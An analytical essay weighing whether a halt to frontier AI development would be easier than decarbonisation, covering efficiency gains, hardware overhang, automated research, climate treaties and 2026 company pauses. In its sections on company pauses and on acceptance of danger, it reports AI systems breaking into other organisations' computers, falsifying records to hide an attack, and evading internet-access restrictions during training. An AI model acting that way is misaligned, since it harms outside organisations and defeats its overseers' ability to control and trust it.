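The highest estimate concerns how quickly developers can match a result others have already achieved. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher took several levels of capability and, for each, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of about 60. Taking other research into account, he expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200. Catching up can be faster than leading because followers know the result is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers.

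One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* called its method unreliable because its estimates of yearly progress ranged from a factor of about 1 to more than 19,000, depending on the level of capability. The same reader still predicted that the compute needed to match one recent model would fall about thirteenfold in a year. The reader warned that this measure probably overstates real progress, because developers may have trained newer models more heavily for the tests, and many newer models use more computation on each answer.

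Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. It attributes much of the gain to better training data. Someone cheating on a halt could copy good data as easily as a good method.

### What five years of progress would do to a limit

Suppose a dangerous system needs 10²⁶ operations to train today. The table shows how many it would need after five years at different rates of progress, and how many H100 chips could then train it in 100 days.

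| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 2 times | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 |

If the computation needed to train the system fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would drop below the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations after about four years and two months, or after about two years and seven months if it fell by a factor of 6. After five years at the faster rate, a private owner could train the system in a little over three weeks on 16 H100s, which the treaty would allow anyone to keep outside a declared facility.

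To keep the same margin of safety, governments would have to lower the limit as fast as methods improved, and each cut would increase the number of developers they had to watch.

These rates cannot apply to every system indefinitely. At 20 times a year, five years of progress would let a single H100 train the system in less than a day, which is hard to believe. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that a very small model using every modern method could match a much larger one. The table is therefore most reliable for the first year or two.

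### How closely open models follow

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show how quickly the leading developers' abilities spread. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from that month, scores 148 on Epoch's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150, and Epoch's rough estimate of its training compute is eleven times higher than for Kimi K2.5.

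The real gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the gap is almost twice as long on the private tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models.

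If only the leading companies stopped, others might therefore match them within a year. Passing them would probably take longer, because the followers would no longer have stronger models to learn from. The gap also affects when a halt should begin, because better models become public with each month of delay. Anyone violating the halt could build on one of these instead of training from scratch.

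### Whether a halt would slow the gains

The measured rates of algorithmic progress come from years when developers were buying more and more chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the progress depended on those purchases. If they are right, AI methods improve with use, as solar panels do. A halt would then become easier to maintain because it would slow the improvements that threaten it, and decarbonisation also gets easier because it speeds up improvements in the technology it needs.

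Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate in the 2024 paper that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold in about a decade. They then trained small models with and without particular improvements to see how much each reduced the compute needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Much larger gains came from two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and about 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for.

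If this pattern holds, a cheat with a few hundred chips would gain far less from new methods than a company with 100,000. But the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers extrapolated the results to training runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also did not test the effect of better data.

Researchers also need chips to discover new methods. One participant in the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever ideas would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive, because people find them by trial and error. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI says that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. A cap on training would make it hard to tell which ideas work at scale. Another participant in the same discussion accepts that limits on hardware will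 eventually fail.

A slower rate would make a large difference. With a gain of 3 times a year, a system that needs 100 times more compute than the limit allows comes within reach in just over four years. If the halt cut the gain to 1.5 times a year, it would take more than eleven. Hidden chips would also wear out, but too slowly to help much. If a tenth of them failed each year, 59% would still work after five years, and even with a gain of 1.5 times a year, those chips could do four and a half times as much as the cheat's full stock could at the start.

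### Hardware overhang

A successful halt could still cause a problem when it ended. In *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, Otto Barten reported Daniel Kokotajlo's fear that chips would keep improving during a halt and make later progress abrupt. AI researchers use the term "hardware overhang" when the world has much more computing power than current AI systems need.

If the world's stock of computing power doubled and methods improved threefold in each year of a five-year halt, a developer could then train a system with the equivalent of 6⁵, or nearly 7,800, times the compute of the largest earlier run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year. With methods also improving threefold a year, total progress before the halt would have been about twelvefold a year. The first big run after the halt would therefore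 bring about three and a half years of progress, at the earlier pace, all at once.

AI would still be less advanced than if developers had kept racing for five more years. But developers would skip the intermediate systems and lose the chance to learn from those systems' failures, and institutions would have less time to react.

Governments could also limit chip production, as the MIRI treaty allows. If they froze the stock of computing power, and the halt also slowed efficiency gains to 1.5 times a year, the jump would shrink from 7,800-fold to less than eightfold, or about ten months of progress at the old rate. Companies would want fewer chips anyway if they could not train larger models, although they would still buy some to serve customers. Governments could end the halt gradually by raising the limit in steps and testing the systems built at each one, but this would not help if the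 halt collapsed in a dispute, because nobody would then control the pace.

Abandoning a climate policy would not cause a jump of this kind, because the CO2 already avoided would stay out of the air. The closest climate parallel is geoengineering. If countries cooled the planet with reflective particles for decades while CO2 built up, and then stopped, much of the masked warming would arrive within a few years.

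### When AI does the research

The argument that a halt would be easy depends on AGI development needing scarce human specialists, whose work AI companies are trying to automate. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though both figures are based on ratings by its own models. Independent evidence is more mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI systems research questions from two unpublished papers. The systems did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

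If AI could do all the work of AI research, each improvement in efficiency would let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they could find the next improvement sooner. Whether this loop speeds up depends on *r*, defined so that doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. The next doubling then requires twice as much work, but research capacity is 2^*r* times as large, so it takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long, which is less time if *r* is greater than 1.

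If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 40% longer than the last. If *r* is 1.5, each takes about 30% less time than the last, so if the first took a year, the tenth would take about 16 days.

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. According to Epoch AI, some assume efficiency gains of only threefold a year, and a higher figure would raise *r*. They also attribute to research some gains that may have come from larger training runs, and excluding those gains would lower *r*. A halt would worsen the shortage of compute. Epoch's reviewer concludes that such a shortage makes a runaway loop less likely but does not rule one out.

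Automation would also change what inspectors have to watch. A secret project would need fewer people, so fewer could leak it, and a country without its own experts could try to build AGI by running someone else's model. The AI systems would still need chips, which inspectors could track. But if a halt left existing models in use, a company could have them work on better training methods while its chips appeared to be serving customers. Inspectors would then have to check what the models were working on as well as the type of computation, and most owners would resist this.

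For this reason Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can automate AI research. In 2025 they cited independent experts whose median estimates for when this will happen ranged from 2028 to 2033. If it happens before a halt begins, the number of human specialists will matter much less than in the original argument.

### Decades of warming and uncertain dates for AGI

Solar power took almost half a century to become cheap. Warming is slow enough that countries can still benefit from the cheaper technology, though the delay did lasting harm. Nobody knows whether AI policy has that much time. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Experts surveyed that spring by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Their definitions differ, and the institute's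 is demanding because it requires AGI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

If the early date is right, starting a halt in time is a bigger problem than efficiency gains during it. The MIRI team expects that registering every covered cluster could take two years, and governments would have to negotiate the treaty first. If the late date is right, engineers have time to finish the chip security and monitoring equipment that inspectors still lack, and clearer evidence of danger might persuade more governments to support a halt. But the MIRI team warns that chips would also spread during the wait and more companies would learn to make them, which would make a halt harder to enforce.

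How long a halt must last is a separate question from when AGI would otherwise arrive. If alignment research took only five years, a halt set well below the danger point might end before better methods allowed developers to reach that point. The lasting ban Aguirre wants would have to remain effective despite every later improvement in chips and methods. Net zero must also last indefinitely, but cheap clean power would help sustain it.

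## What agreements on climate and on AI have achieved

Governments have achieved more against climate change than towards a halt to AI development. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was on course for about 4°C of warming by 2100. Current policies put it on course for 2.8°C, still well above the agreed limits. No government has set a binding limit on training more capable AI. However, large-scale campaigning for one began only in 2023, and even the most successful environmental treaty came thirteen years after scientists identified the danger.

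### Why the ozone treaty worked and Kyoto struggled

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from harmful sunlight. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. In 1990 they replaced this target with a complete phase-out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

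The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it, China and other developing countries had no targets, and world emissions kept rising.

Sunstein explains the difference mainly by what each treaty offered the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits worth $3,575 billion, because without it more than five million Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165. Even if the United States had cut CFCs alone, it would have gained $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. Cutting CFCs was therefore in its interest whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

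Prominent analyses of the Kyoto Protocol put its benefits to the United States far below its costs. One influential study estimated the American cost at $325 billion, within a range from $91 billion with worldwide trading of emission permits to $852 billion with no trading. The Senate, which had voted 80–2 in 1987 for strong action on ozone, voted 95–0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

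Other countries also pursued their own interests at Kyoto. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level. Its economic collapse had already reduced them to 70% of that level, so it had permits to sell. Germany's emissions had fallen by more than its target required, largely because East German industry had shut down.

The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) replied that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how many more measures are needed to address it. He also doubted that cost-benefit analysis could be meaningfully applied to the climate. His first criticism supports the argument that halting AI would be easier than decarbonising, because AI development, like CFC production, is a narrow activity. His second applies even more strongly to AI, because the probability of a catastrophe is too uncertain for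 anyone to calculate its expected cost.

The small number of companies making CFCs, often mentioned in accounts of Montreal's success, delayed action at first and later sped it up. DuPont, the largest, told the Senate that the ozone theory was purely speculative. In Britain, Imperial Chemical Industries had so much influence that the government led the opposition to controls. DuPont changed sides in 1986, apparently because it had made progress on substitutes and expected to sell them around the world. Because there were so few producers, its change of position altered the politics of the whole industry.

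### Which of these conditions a halt would meet

The table compares the conditions that helped Montreal with those for Kyoto and for a halt to AI development.

| Condition | Montreal | Kyoto | A halt to AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected American gain | About 170 times the cost | Far below the cost, by prominent estimates | Depends on how likely a catastrophe is |
| American gain from acting alone | About 65 times the cost | Very little | A short delay before others catch up |
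| Substitutes | Nearly ready by 1986 | Mostly expensive in 1997 | Specialised tools, but no safe superintelligence |
| Main producers | A few chemical companies | Fuel companies and everyone who burns fuel | A few AI companies |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade restrictions | None | Possibly a loss of access to chips |
| Earlier American limits at home | A ban on most CFC spray cans from 1978 | None | None |

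Like the Montreal Protocol, a halt to AI development would involve few producers. Governments could also penalise countries that did not join by refusing to sell them AI chips, much as the protocol's members restricted trade with outsiders. But the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips in order to stay ahead. The threat of restrictions gives a country no reason to accept a halt if it expects them either way, so the threat would work only if joining brought access to chips for permitted uses.

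The most important difference is what a country gains by acting alone. American cuts in CFCs would have protected Americans even if no other country had followed. If the United States alone stopped AI development, it would give up its lead in return for a delay that MIRI estimates at about six months. It would have good reason to stop alone only if it thought that its own developers were the main danger or that other countries would soon follow.

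Ozone policy also differed from climate policy in that the United States set limits at home before it sought them abroad. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) warned that American governments seldom succeed when they try to create domestic policy through international negotiations, as they did with Kyoto. When the United States asked other countries to ban CFC spray cans in 1983, it had already banned most of its own and had little more to lose. A president who sought a treaty to halt AI today would be asking American companies to accept limits that no American law imposes.

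National positions can change, though. The United States led on ozone and resisted action on climate, while the European Community did the reverse. Sunstein attributes these reversals to differences in national interest, public opinion and the influence of companies. Clear evidence that AI threatened Americans could make the politics of a halt more like those of the Montreal Protocol, just as the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 strengthened the case for limiting CFCs.

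### What the Paris Agreement has changed

*A Tale of Two Architectures* (Bodansky, 2011) distinguishes treaties that prescribe what each country must do from those that let countries set their own commitments. Kyoto was mainly prescriptive. Paris lets each government write its own pledge, which it must renew every five years, and sets no penalty for missing it. This made the agreement easier to join. President Barack Obama could accept it without Senate approval, but for the same reason President Donald Trump could leave it, which he has done twice.

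Projected warming has fallen from about 4°C when countries signed the Paris Agreement to 2.8°C under current policies, according to a Reuters report carried by RenewEconomy. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) credits the agreement with a key role in this fall. Nobody can measure that role exactly, because solar panels were getting cheaper before 2015 and would have kept getting cheaper without the agreement. It probably helped by encouraging governments to subsidise clean energy and set targets. The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026) adds that UNEP found coal and oil growing more slowly than forecast, and climate policies cutting emissions in many places.

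Recent progress has been slow. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered the projection under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, and the 2026 edition left it unchanged. If countries carried out their pledges, warming would reach 2.6°C, compared with 2.3–2.5°C in the previous year's report, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) quotes one of the report's authors, who attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal and to higher estimates of past emissions. Warming would be about 2.1°C if countries also met their separate net-zero targets, many of which are decades away.

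The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will deliver has narrowed mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

UNEP also no longer expects warming to stay below 1.5°C. In its most ambitious pathway, warming now peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Even if countries carried out all their pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above that pathway and 6 billion above one that keeps warming below 2°C, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary. Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, so the gaps equal about 27% and 10% of that total.

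Returning to 1.5°C would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century. That averages more than 4 billion tonnes a year, about 2,000 times what the newer removal methods now remove. UNEP is unsure whether this can be done.

### The climate conference in Antalya

Countries at the annual UN climate conference decide by consensus, so any one of nearly 200 can block a text. In November 2026, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended without its main agreement. The final draft acknowledged that the world would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it.

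At the 2023 conference in Dubai, countries agreed to move away from fossil fuels. More than 80 of them wanted to strengthen that promise at the 2025 conference in Brazil, but some oil producers objected, and the final text only alluded to the earlier decision, as Bardsley (2025) reported in *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment*.

Participants disagree about who caused the failure in Antalya. Ireland's climate minister, who spoke for the EU, blamed "some oil states", according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency who say that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, but that the EU then objected to trade provisions.

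The conference settled 36 other items, including rules for international carbon markets. It adopted nothing under its programme on cutting emissions because Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft, according to an Indian think tank's statement in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). A target to supply 35% of the world's final energy as electricity by 2035 remained voluntary.

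The rejected COP31 cover deal would not have forced any country to cut emissions, and its failure did not cancel any national law or pledge. In allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft*, Yamide Dagnet of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, contrasts the outcome with the progress of clean energy, which economics, security and health concerns are driving. Decarbonisation can continue after a failed conference because people still want to buy solar panels. A halt to AI development has no such momentum, but it could start with an agreement between two governments, without the consent of 200.

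### Pauses by single companies

An open letter in March 2023, which Geoffrey Hinton declined to support, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. No leading developer stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

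Later in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise when it revised its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition makes sense for a company in a race, but the pledge would lapse when the race is close and companies are under the most pressure to take risks.

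That summer, several companies did pause some of their work, after their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. In July OpenAI found that its systems had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped part of the later training of its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In a post at the end of August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

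OpenAI paused work on its models again in September, after a system in training got round restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved software tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

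These pauses support one part of the case that a halt would be easy. OpenAI could stop training within days, without replacing equipment or taking away models that customers already used. No country could stop burning coal that quickly. But the pauses were short or partial, OpenAI and Anthropic decided when to end them, and their rivals did not have to pause.

### Promises that cover several companies

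An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

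Evaluators may find dangers that a company has missed, but their presence does not slow development. Coordinating the pace would slow it, but no company can do that alone. Competition law might also prevent rivals from agreeing to delay their products, so they would probably need a government's permission. Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The launch was consistent with what Amodei had promised, which did not include stopping before other companies did.

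At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

| Step | Who takes part | Does it stop training? | Who can end it |
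|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | One company | Only if safeguards fell short | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pauses, summer and autumn 2026 | One company | Some of it, for a time | OpenAI |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | No | Any of the six, for itself |
| US-China incident channel, agreed September 2026 | Two governments | No | Either government |

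Some governments have passed binding laws on AI, but these regulate development without capping it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify officials, test the model and reduce its risks, but it may still build a larger one. A halt would need a rule that prohibited further development even if the developer had completed the required paperwork and tests.

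The accord resembles the Paris Agreement in that each participant is largely responsible for its own performance. Partial compliance is worth less for a halt to AI development than for decarbonisation, so such loose promises would be useful mainly as a first step towards stricter rules.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold regular talks, with the next round due in November. China's foreign ministry describes the subject as the risks and benefits of AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

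Even the channel depends on decisions that the United States and China have not yet made. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

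The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese state agency Xinhua described the new understanding more loosely, quoting Xi as saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement but gives no terms, and other coverage of the summit does not confirm it.

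None of this limits what either country may build. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders on the same day, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that his government also tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips that day. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

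Climate diplomacy offers some hope for an agreement on AI. Obama and Xi announced national emissions targets together in November 2014, after years of mutual blame, and their announcement helped make the Paris Agreement possible thirteen months later. But both leaders came to that meeting with a target. In 2026 neither Trump nor Xi has offered to limit the training of AI models, and a channel for reporting accidents is meant for use while development continues.

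### How far people accept each danger

Climate scientists have settled whether people are warming the planet. A 2021 review of the scientific literature by Mark Lynas and colleagues found more than 99% agreement that they are. The world is already about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, and people can see some of the damage in heatwaves, fires and floods.

AI researchers are divided about the danger of extinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second outcome is only one way the first could happen,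 so it cannot be more likely. The answers evidently depend partly on how the question is worded.

Other groups are less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. Even the lower figure would be alarming for most technologies, but a government can more easily ignore a danger when estimates of it differ by a factor of eight.

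The incidents of 2026 have given officials something more concrete to respond to. VOA reports that nearly 700 OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face and falsified records to try to hide it, and that Australia accused an OpenAI system of breaching a government health portal. These events show that developers cannot always control their systems, but not that such systems could overpower humanity, so they are weaker evidence for extinction than the ozone hole was for the danger of CFCs. Still, OpenAI paused within weeks of discovering the attack, whereas the 2023 letter had brought no pause.

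### Why wide support has not brought fast action

Polls find broad support for action on both problems, but the results depend on the question. After the 2023 letter, the polling company YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause in some AI development and 19% to 23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked a similar question in what its researchers considered more neutral terms and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, found that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept AI after adequate tests, so it is weak evidence of how long respondents would support a halt.

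Climate polls have been larger and have covered more countries. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for a paper published in 2024. They found that 89% wanted their government to do more about global warming and 69% said they would give 1% of their income each month to fight it. Support is lower when a question names a specific sum. In a 2019 poll by the *Washington Post* and KFF, a health research organisation, nearly half of Americans were willing to pay an extra $2 a month in tax on their electricity to combat climate change, and just over a quarter were willing to pay $10.

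A halt to AI development would not add a charge to anyone's electricity bill, so it might lose less support than climate action does when governments legislate. But most AI polls have not asked whether people would accept a fall in the value of their pensions or a risk that China would take the lead. Their results are therefore more comparable to the 89% who want more climate action than to the quarter who would pay $10 a month for it.

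Voters also have other priorities. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of Americans said the economy should be a top priority for the president and Congress, and 36% said climate change should be. A politician who ignores an issue most voters care about only mildly may lose few votes, and avoids a fight with well-organised companies.

People also underestimate how many others agree with them. Those in Andre's survey thought only 43% of their compatriots would give 1% of their income, far below the true figure. People who think most others are indifferent are less likely to campaign or make sacrifices. Campaigners for a halt might gain just by publicising the polls, but they would still have to persuade the governments whose companies lead in AI. American withdrawal has weakened the Paris Agreement without ending it, and other countries are still cutting their emissions. But a halt to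 AI development without the United States would leave out the companies that build most of the leading models.
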